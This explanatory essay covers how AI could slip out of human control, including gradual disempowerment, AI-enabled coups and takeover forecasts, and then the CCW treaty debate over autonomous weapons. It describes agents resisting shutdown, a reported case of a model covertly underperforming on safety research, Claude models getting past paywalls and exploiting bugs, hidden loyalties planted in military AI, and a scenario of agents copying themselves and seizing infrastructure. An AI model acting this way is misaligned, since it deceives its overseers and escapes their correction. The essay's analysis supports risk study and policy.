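In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans", perhaps endangering whole societies or the species. Under this broad definition, an AI that has never hurt anyone is potentially rogue if it is powerful enough to do such harm and nobody can guarantee that it won't.

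Bengio starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so engineers could in principle build a computer that learns as well as a person. It would soon overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than anyone can. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so a superintelligent system whose goals did not include human well-being could do enormous harm.

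Information, money and computing power help with almost any goal, so an AI system that plans well may try to get them even if nobody wanted it to or told it to. Bengio imagines a military AI whose task is to destroy an enemy's computer networks. The AI might treat the enemy's people as obstacles and act against them in ways its commanders never intended.

The same reasoning suggests why an agent might resist correction, even without a survival instinct or any dislike of people. An agent with the goal of keeping every army unit supplied couldn't make deliveries if it were shut down, so preventing a shutdown would be a step towards its goal, just as ordering more fuel would be.

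Bengio compares such systems to corporations. Society wants companies to provide useful things without doing harm. That is hard to turn into a rule, so society tells them to make a profit within the law. Some then pollute because paying the fine is cheaper, or lobby to change the law. But companies depend on human employees, who can talk to a journalist or refuse to take part.

Resisting correction would often be useful to an agent, but it doesn't follow that real agents will do it. Developers also train models to accept being stopped, and that training may work. Bengio accepts that harm might not follow, but argues that nobody yet knows how to guarantee safe behaviour, and that a slight mismatch between an AI's goals and human goals could matter a great deal if the AI were much more powerful than humans.

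When Bengio wrote this, language models had little or no ability to act on their own. They now work as agents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that one of the company's models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that the leading models are becoming harder to oversee.

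The Claude models that got past paywalls and exploited bugs were still trying to finish tasks that people had given them, and neither report is evidence of a plan to seize power. But the two findings are worse together, because a supervisor who doesn't notice that a model is quietly doing bad work can't correct it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could end up with no say in what happens even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Their argument has six steps.

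1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. As machines take over the work and the thinking, people's deliberate and unplanned influence both weaken.
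4. Markets and governments already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble spreads between them. For example, a rich company can buy political influence and use it to get richer.
6. People could eventually have so little influence that they couldn't secure even food and shelter.

The unplanned influence in the second step is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A government that needs tax revenue has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, even if it doesn't care about them. It also needs soldiers and police who will obey, so it can't treat their families too badly.

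Citizens could lose influence over their government as it comes to depend less on their taxes. If a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on workers and a quarter of them go on strike, it loses 15% of its revenue. If AI companies pay nearly all the tax and workers pay only 4%, the same strike costs the government 1%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to listen to their citizens.

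People might not feel poor while this happened. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. If AI made the economy 100 times larger while people's share of all income fell to 5%, they would be five times richer than before. But AI systems and the companies running them would control 19 times as much income as everyone else, and could outbid people for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence "relative disempowerment", which becomes absolute when people struggle to meet their basic needs.

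Competition makes this hard to stop. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials and soldiers may fear falling behind its rivals. If AI takes people's jobs, the government can keep them from starving by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people then depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

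### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedback loops that make things worse and leaves out people fighting back as they lose their jobs and influence. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier protesters.

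He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party can restrict any technology that threatens its authority. Disempowerment might therefore go far in some countries and stall or reverse in others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict that it will be "global and permanent".

Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but the history he cites is mixed. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, and the looms stayed. The farm workers did better. In *Captain Swing*, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. But farmers still needed those workers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that one day nobody might need human workers. They also expect that governments with AI-equipped security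 forces could suppress a revolt. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed early, while employers and armies still depend on people.

The comparison with oil states is also open to challenge. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. In a 2011 study covering many decades, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Pensioners also keep their votes and benefits after they stop working. Strong institutions may therefore outlast the economic need that helped to create them, though this has not been tested in a country where almost nobody works.

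Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection when the paper appeared. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user intended. A voter with a loyal and very capable AI adviser could ask which policies would leave ordinary people powerless, and vote against those policies.

This is a good argument, but good advice doesn't remove competition. An honest adviser might tell a company director that everyone would be better off if all companies kept people in charge, but that her company would go bankrupt if it were the only one to do so. The outcome then depends on whether companies and countries can make and enforce agreements, which AI could also help with. *Gradual Disempowerment* is persuasive about the direction competition pushes, but less so about how far things would go before people changed course.

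### Seizing power without soldiers

A would-be dictator needs other people to carry out orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed the next day.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone who helps build a military system could give it a loyalty that stays hidden until the day of the coup. Or a few people at an AI company might have sole use of a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

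Machines would also make a plot easier to keep secret. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If machines do most of the work and only 20 people need to know, the chance rises to 82%. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Human refusal to carry out orders has never been a dependable safeguard. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing, but the army went in under another commander and killed many civilians. Machines might do better, since developers can train them to refuse some orders. Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies and governments to make sure that their systems won't help with a coup, and to have outsiders check them for secret loyalties. But the people who decide which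 orders a machine refuses may be the ones planning the coup.

Keeping power would also take fewer people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. If each resident spoke or wrote 10,000 words a day, the total would be roughly 210 billion tokens. At ten cents per million tokens, the price of some small language models in 2025, software could process it all for about $21,000 a day. The government would still have to collect the words, and the software would raise many false alarms.

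The Stasi's surveillance did not save East Germany's regime. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces waiting for them did not attack. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that could use AI both to predict a protest and to break it up without asking anyone to use violence.

Even a very secure dictatorship in one country would be an existential catastrophe only if it came to dominate the other great powers, or if equally secure dictatorships arose in all of them. Most dictatorships end when the ruler dies, the army changes sides or another country wins a war. Machines could prevent a mutiny and might go on enforcing a dead ruler's orders, but foreign governments would still be free to oppose the regime.

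A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines also removes the people who could help switch the machines off. Someone might therefore use AI to seize power and then lose that power to the AI.

### What armed machines would add

Autonomous weapons could contribute to each kind of loss of control, though none of them strictly requires such weapons.

| How people lose control | What armed machines would add | Why they might make little difference |
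| --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents resist correction | Force that an agent could take over through software alone | A very capable agent could obtain force in other ways |
| Institutions stop needing people | The means to put down protests without soldiers | People could lose their influence without any violence |
| A small group seizes power | Troops that neither refuse nor talk | The group might have enough human supporters, as past dictators did |

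People who fear a rogue AI disagree about how much its access to weapons matters. On one view, an AI running in a data centre has no way to force people to do anything, and a country that automates its army gives it one. An AI that got into the command software would control thousands of armed machines at once. Modest hacking skills might be enough if military software is as poorly protected as American auditors found it to be in 2018.

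On the other view, a sufficiently capable system wouldn't need an existing army. It could hack computers, persuade or pay people, and eventually design its own weapons. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling some systems trained entirely inside a data centre, according to the notes to a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

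Autonomous weapons could greatly increase the risk of takeover by some AI systems and barely change it for others. If an AI has a 5% chance of taking control without armed machines and a 30% chance with them, the machines add 25 percentage points. If it has a 95% chance without them, they can add at most five. Weapons therefore matter most when the AI is moderately capable, or when people using it to seize power have too few supporters. Keeping weapons under human control would protect a country better against a coup than against a superintelligence.

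Kempkey and colleagues examine how smaller wars, such as civil wars and wars between minor powers, could make humanity more likely to lose control to AI. A losing army may deploy an AI before anyone has checked it properly. A government short of officials may then let the AI handle intelligence, supplies and orders to troops. Each of these decisions may be sensible by itself, but together they would give a misaligned system information, power and freedom from supervision.

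Such a failure would also be hard to stop in a war zone. Outsiders might not notice that anything was wrong, or might blame the enemy for what the AI had done. Even if they identified the cause, they might be unable to reach the computers safely, and there might be no single authority with the right to shut them down.

Kempkey and her co-authors call this the most speculative part of their paper and don't try to estimate the risk. The risk depends on small states and armed groups getting AI capable enough to be dangerous. Armies at war may also prefer familiar weapons to unpredictable ones, and AI might strengthen a weak government by improving its records and reducing corruption. The war in Ukraine fits both sides of the argument, since it has spread drones and software very quickly, but people still fly most of the drones after more than four years of fighting.

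### The dispute among AI companies

Some people might hand over control willingly. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) describes a debate in the AI industry about whether people should step aside for a superintelligent AI. It reports that some people at Anthropic think a sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions.

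Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned against losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic, so both men had a commercial reason to draw attention to the story.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his view, no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with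 him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). But The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

None of these leaders publicly argued for letting AI govern people, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Castro explains that Amodei's position separates whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of the work, analysis and decision-making that people do now. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this separation won't last. A minister who relies on AI to draft a law, explain it and predict its effects still signs it, but may have no independent way to judge it. A more useful test is whether people could take the decisions back, which requires officials who still know how to make them.

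Amodei also said that the world may need limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. This process has partly begun at his own company. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September and is speeding up development of the next model.

### Forecasts of a takeover

Christiano thinks recursive self-improvement could become uncontrollable very soon. He helped invent the standard method of training models from human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that a person could no more stop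 them than stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after.

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) summarises how Christiano thinks this could happen. A large group of AI agents working inside an AI company gains control of it and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over internet-connected infrastructure and overthrow the American government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within six to 12 months, though he stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

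Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He puts the chance over three years at close to 50% if AI companies do nothing to prevent it, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). A steady risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so he must expect the danger to grow. If the first year's risk is 10%, the risk in each of the next two years would have to be about 25% for the total to reach 50%.

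Christiano also thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Since he puts the chance of a takeover at 10%, he seems to expect that most such systems would not take over in that time. But he doesn't think any single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI itself will find a better one. That would require AI systems to do honest work on safety research, so OpenAI's finding is especially worrying.

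These warnings deserve attention partly because Christiano used to be more optimistic. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

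Many experts think estimates of existential risk from AI have little basis. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Even the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, says that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

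In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also gave reasons to expect no takeover. They think organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that intelligence gives an AI little power unless people connect it to important systems. Companies and regulators can limit those connections with audits, monitoring and ordinary security. This argument is fairly convincing for hospitals and power grids, but less so for AI companies, which adopt their own systems very quickly. Christiano's scenario begins inside one of these companies. RAND found that to cause extinction, an AI would need to control physical systems and keep running after society collapsed. That finding is less relevant to a takeover, since an AI in charge could leave society running.

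Waiting won't soon settle how likely an AI takeover is. Someone might think Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of takeover in the next year and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% are equally likely to be right. After a year without a takeover, they should still give Christiano's estimate a 47% chance of being right (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999)).

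## The proposal to ban autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long wanted a pre-emptive ban, one that governments agree on before the weapons are in wide use. They do not want to wait for proof of how much harm the weapons could do. Governments have discussed the idea under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014 but have still not started to negotiate a treaty.

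### How the campaign began

In September 2009 the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted governments to discuss prohibiting armed autonomous robots and to keep nuclear weapons off all unmanned vehicles. The armed drones known at the time had human pilots, so few officials considered the issue urgent.

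The idea reached a much wider public in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*. *Losing Humanity* argued that a fully autonomous weapon could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for its mistakes, and it cited predictions that such weapons were 20 to 30 years away. Two days after its publication, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and the CCW talks began a year later.

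AI researchers joined the call for a ban in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that more than 4,000 of them eventually signed. The signatories thought autonomous weapons were "years, not decades" away and feared an arms race. They expected the weapons to become cheap, because they need no rare materials, and to end up with terrorists and dictators. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would not have covered missile defences.

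The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group. The group later listed what such control requires (Article 36, 2016): predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; human judgement and a chance to intervene in time; and someone accountable for the result. An officer who had to decide within ten seconds, based on a confidence score, would lack at least two of these.

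The campaign's demands have narrowed since then. Stop Killer Robots (2020), as the campaign now calls itself, asked for a treaty prohibiting all fully autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war and is influential in the talks, aims "not to ban all autonomous weapons" but to prohibit the least acceptable ones and restrict the others.

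### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of a ban often cite the CCW's earlier ban on blinding lasers. The CCW has a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers, and at a conference in October 1995 its members adopted one that prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The American army was developing such weapons at the time, and a Chinese state company was advertising one at arms fairs, but no army had used them widely. The United States opposed a ban until shortly before the conference. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 member states, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report on the CCW.

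Armies gave up very little when blinding lasers were banned. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even if this accidentally blinds someone. A laser that blinds one soldier at a time also adds little to what armies can already do with rifles.

| Condition | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons that target people | All autonomous weapons |
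| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow definition | Yes, lasers designed to blind permanently | Fairly narrow, but new software can change what a drone targets | No, they range from torpedoes to drones |
| Little military value | Yes, other weapons did the same job | No, they would keep working when jamming cuts off pilots | No, navies rely on them against missiles |
| No wide use | Yes, mostly prototypes | Probably, apart from landmines | No, armed forces had at least 49 systems by 2017 |
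| Consent of the main military powers | Yes, in the end | No | No |

The protocol banning blinding laser weapons has lasted three decades, so a pre-emptive ban can work. But the protocol is weak evidence that a ban would hold for a weapon that armies badly want.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit and restrict

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict all others.

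The ban on targeting people would cover any autonomous weapon that reacts to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that also appears in the 1997 treaty against landmines. It would also cover weapons whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the pattern that sets a weapon off, such as the heat and shape of a tank or the outline of a human body. The ban would therefore prohibit a sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a fence, but allow a drone that targets tanks, even though it kills their crews.

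The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon would not risk breaking the law. Soldiers become unlawful targets when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a machine would have to recognise this every time. The ICRC also fears that criminals and terrorists would get hold of these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

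The proposal's ban on unpredictable weapons would apply when users cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so this ban partly repeats existing law. It would also need a threshold, since nobody can test a weapon in every situation. If a drone makes 1,000 test flights without a wrongful attack, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 could make about 30 wrongful attacks in one operation, and a lawyer would have to decide whether the weapon is predictable enough.

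The autonomous weapons that the proposal would still allow could attack only what lawyers call military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. These remain military objectives while the weapon is on its way. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but the troops might get off before a drone reaches it.

Governments have accepted much less than this. The CCW's group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the Pentagon's, but it excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. So a drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has just selected would probably not count.

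The experts agreed that armed forces should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an operation, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. They did not agree to ban weapons that target people. The ICRC's rule on unpredictable weapons was in their July draft and had wide support, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the final text omits it.

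Governments disagree about whether the definition of autonomous weapons should include the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that China, Russia, the United States, Ukraine and others insist on keeping the word, while countries such as Brazil, Ireland and Mexico object. If it stays, a government could argue that the rules do not cover a weapon built to destroy unmanned equipment.

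### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Diplomats from the CCW's member states met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one.

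| Proposal | What states would write | Deadline | Meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| The plan that most states backed early in the week | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
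| What the conference adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty made concessions on the last night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both powers, but his account is consistent with *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026), which attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition.

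The experts will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and again in 2028. They will then recommend, also by consensus, whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiations. The new task is slightly more ambitious than the old one because the experts must write the instrument itself, not only its "elements". However, Russia and the United States can each still veto the result.

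The American government argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that nobody has shown a need for more. It prefers a non-binding document because states could apply it immediately and update it as technology changes. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Russia also considers existing law sufficient, and India and Turkey share the American preference for guidelines.

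China's position is less clear. It has said since 2018 that it would support banning fully autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it defined the unacceptable kind very narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support banning it without giving up much.

### How many countries want a treaty

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 to call on the CCW's members to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was one of nine countries that abstained. Stop Killer Robots gives the same total in favour in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote does not show that 163 countries want a ban, because a country could support negotiations on an "instrument" without wanting it to be binding.

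Other counts are lower because they use stricter criteria. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) finds that 130 states have at some point supported a binding instrument, and that 76 wanted to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of those 76, 70 are CCW members, or 55% of the membership. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a figure from halfway through the November conference, but Jurist describes those 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Most countries seem to want binding rules, but few of the countries that build the most advanced weapons do.

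Countries that support a ban could negotiate a treaty without the others. Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* argues for a forum where no single state has a veto. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs moved their negotiations out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to avoid a veto, and finished their treaties in 1997 and 2008. A majority in the UN General Assembly also produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

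### Reasons to act early

A ban is easier to agree on while few people depend on the weapon. Once an army has trained units to use it and companies earn money from it, officers and shareholders will defend it. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group of experts, told Reuters (2026) that "we will be overtaken by technological developments" if governments wait. The Pentagon's request for $54.6 billion supports his view. But governments are also reluctant to give up a weapon early, before they know how useful it is.

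Supporters also hope that a ban would stigmatize the weapons, so that even countries outside the treaty would be embarrassed to use them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, yet the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, and the United States largely stopped using them. But Russia has since laid mines across much of Ukraine, and the United States gave some to Ukraine in 2024. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, left the treaty in late 2025 and early 2026, so a stigma seems to work best on countries that feel safe.

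Aguirre and others see a ban as practice for governing more powerful AI. Diplomats would get used to working with AI researchers, and governments would have accepted that machines should not do certain things. The benefit might be modest, though, because the technical problems differ. Training the most powerful models takes data centres large enough for satellites to see, whereas anyone can copy a targeting program onto a memory stick. Limits on advanced AI might therefore be easier to check than limits on drones. A ban that governments signed and then ignored could also discourage them from trying again.

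### Checking a weapon that can change overnight

Since a piloted drone can look the same as an autonomous one, inspectors would have to examine the software. But even if an army let them read the code, it could install a different program after they left.

In 2013 Altmann and another physicist, Mark Gubrud, proposed checking strikes instead of machines. For every strike, an army would store the sensor data and the operator's order. It would then compute a short code from this record and make the code available to inspectors. Changing anything in the record would change the code, so the army could not rewrite the record without being caught. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the code.

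Inspectors would not need to check many records. If 1% of strikes had no human order behind them, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such strike 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Three hundred is a tiny share of the roughly 820,000 hits Ukrainian units recorded in 2025. But sampling works only if the list of strikes is complete and accurate. An army could leave out its illegal strikes or invent an operator's order at the time of the strike. It could also have an officer approve everything the machine suggested, which would satisfy the inspectors without giving anyone meaningful control.

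Some treaties work without inspectors, including the one on blinding lasers. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has none either, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. A few hundred hidden drones would not change a war or threaten a large population, though a million might. An army would find it hard to build, store and practise with that many in secret, especially as it would probably need Chinese parts. Inspectors might therefore detect preparations for mass killing even if they missed smaller violations.

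### Defectors and lost defences

Opponents object that a ban would hurt only the countries that obey it. The American government has long feared that a treaty would hinder useful applications in countries that comply (Breaking Defense, 2023). If Russia let drones find and attack soldiers on their own and Ukraine did not, Ukraine would still need a pilot for every such attack and would lose more drones to jamming.

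The ICRC's version would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it. Ukraine could still send autonomous drones against tanks, artillery and radars, and piloted drones against soldiers. But almost 30% of the hits Ukrainian units recorded in 2025 were on personnel, and Ukraine has fewer people to spare than Russia.

Countries could reserve the right to respond in kind if an enemy broke the ban first. Many did this when they joined the 1925 treaty against poison gas. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War kept large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, partly because they feared retaliation. The equivalent of those stocks for autonomous weapons would be tested software, ready to install. If every country kept such software, the ban could collapse within days of an accusation that someone had broken it.

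Terrorists would not obey a ban on autonomous weapons, and they might assemble a few hundred autonomous drones from hobby parts. But large-scale production normally takes a state, so a ban that kept governments from stockpiling such drones would also leave fewer for terrorists to buy or steal.

A total ban would remove useful defensive weapons, but this objection is weak against the ICRC's proposals. Close-in guns, Patriot batteries and interceptor drones would remain legal because they attack missiles, aircraft and other drones. The proposals would ban sentry guns that fire at people without human approval. South Korea has tested sentry guns near its border with North Korea, with a person approving each shot, and it would have to keep requiring that approval.

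If Arkin is right that machines could fight more lawfully than soldiers, a ban might also lead to more civilian deaths. The American working paper similarly argues that well-used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. A ban only on targeting people would probably preserve most of that benefit, because a drone could still use autonomy to hit a tank and miss the house beside it. Governments could also set a date to review the ban in case machines become much better at recognising surrender.

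### Whether the ban would still be pre-emptive

It has been too late for decades to ban all autonomous weapons pre-emptively, since navies already used automatic guns when the campaign for a ban began. A ban on weapons that target people would be closer to pre-emptive. Apart from landmines, the only evidence that anyone has used such weapons is a few disputed reports, and pilots still guide most of the drones that kill soldiers in Ukraine.

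*Losing Humanity* cites experts who expected fully autonomous weapons between 2032 and 2042, but in 2025 Ukrainian intelligence was already describing a Russian drone that could search for its own targets. The ICRC (2026) warns that armed forces are loosening their limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they use them against.

The blinding-laser protocol came into force two years and nine months after it was adopted. The earliest likely date for CCW members to adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons is their meeting in late 2028. If that protocol took equally long, it would come into force in the second half of 2031. At the current pace of automation, a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would by then probably require armies to give up weapons they were already using. Governments have given up landmines and chemical weapons, but this is harder than agreeing to ban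 a weapon before anyone has it.

### Dangers a ban on targeting people would leave

Most ways automated decisions could lead to a catastrophe do not involve a machine that recognises a person and fires.

| Danger | Effect of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people |
| --- | --- |
| Mass killing by drone swarms | Fewer such drones in the world, though a government planning genocide might ignore the ban |
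| A hacked fleet | Some reduction, but an attacker could still misdirect drones built to hit vehicles |
| An accidental clash between drone boats | None, because they aim at boats |
| A false warning of nuclear attack | None |
| Cyberattacks by military AI agents | None |
| Careless approval of recommended targets | None, because a person formally decides |
| A coup with machines in place of soldiers | Some reduction, if the ban also covered police and use within a country |
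| A takeover by AI agents | Very little |

The ban would do the most to prevent drone massacres, which are very unlikely to end the species, and nothing to prevent nuclear war. It is therefore unlikely to reduce the risk of human extinction much, even if it is well worth having for other reasons.

The ICRC's proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons are less well known than its proposed prohibitions, but they could do more to prevent accidental wars. If navies had to limit how long their drone boats patrolled, where they went and what they could attack, and had to be able to switch them off, a clash would be less likely to start and easier to contain. Governments have also objected less to the restrictions than to the prohibitions.

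### National rules and voluntary agreements

Countries that oppose a treaty usually offer rules of their own. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Designers must test the weapons in realistic conditions. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request input from its operator. This would help with the runaway errors that worry Scharre.

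The directive does not prohibit any kind of weapon or require a person to approve each strike. Systems that defend ships and bases under human supervision do not need the special approval, and the deputy defense secretary can waive it for other systems when there is an urgent military need. An American president can also have the directive rewritten without asking Congress or other countries. President Trump's deadline for the latest update had passed by the end of September 2026.

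In February 2023 the American government published a declaration of voluntary "best practices" for all military AI, including systems that are not weapons. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but not Russia or China. Voluntary rules can cover warning systems and decision-support software, which a weapons treaty would not cover. But at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of voluntary principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

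Rival countries can also take modest steps to build confidence, such as setting up hotlines or agreeing on rules for encounters between unmanned ships. These steps don't require a definition of an autonomous weapon or any inspectors. Each side can see whether the other's ships keep their distance, but it can't see whether the other has kept a promise about software. Such steps would reduce the risk of an accidental war more directly than a ban on targeting people would, but they would not protect civilians whose own government used drones against them.

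### Anthropic's refusal

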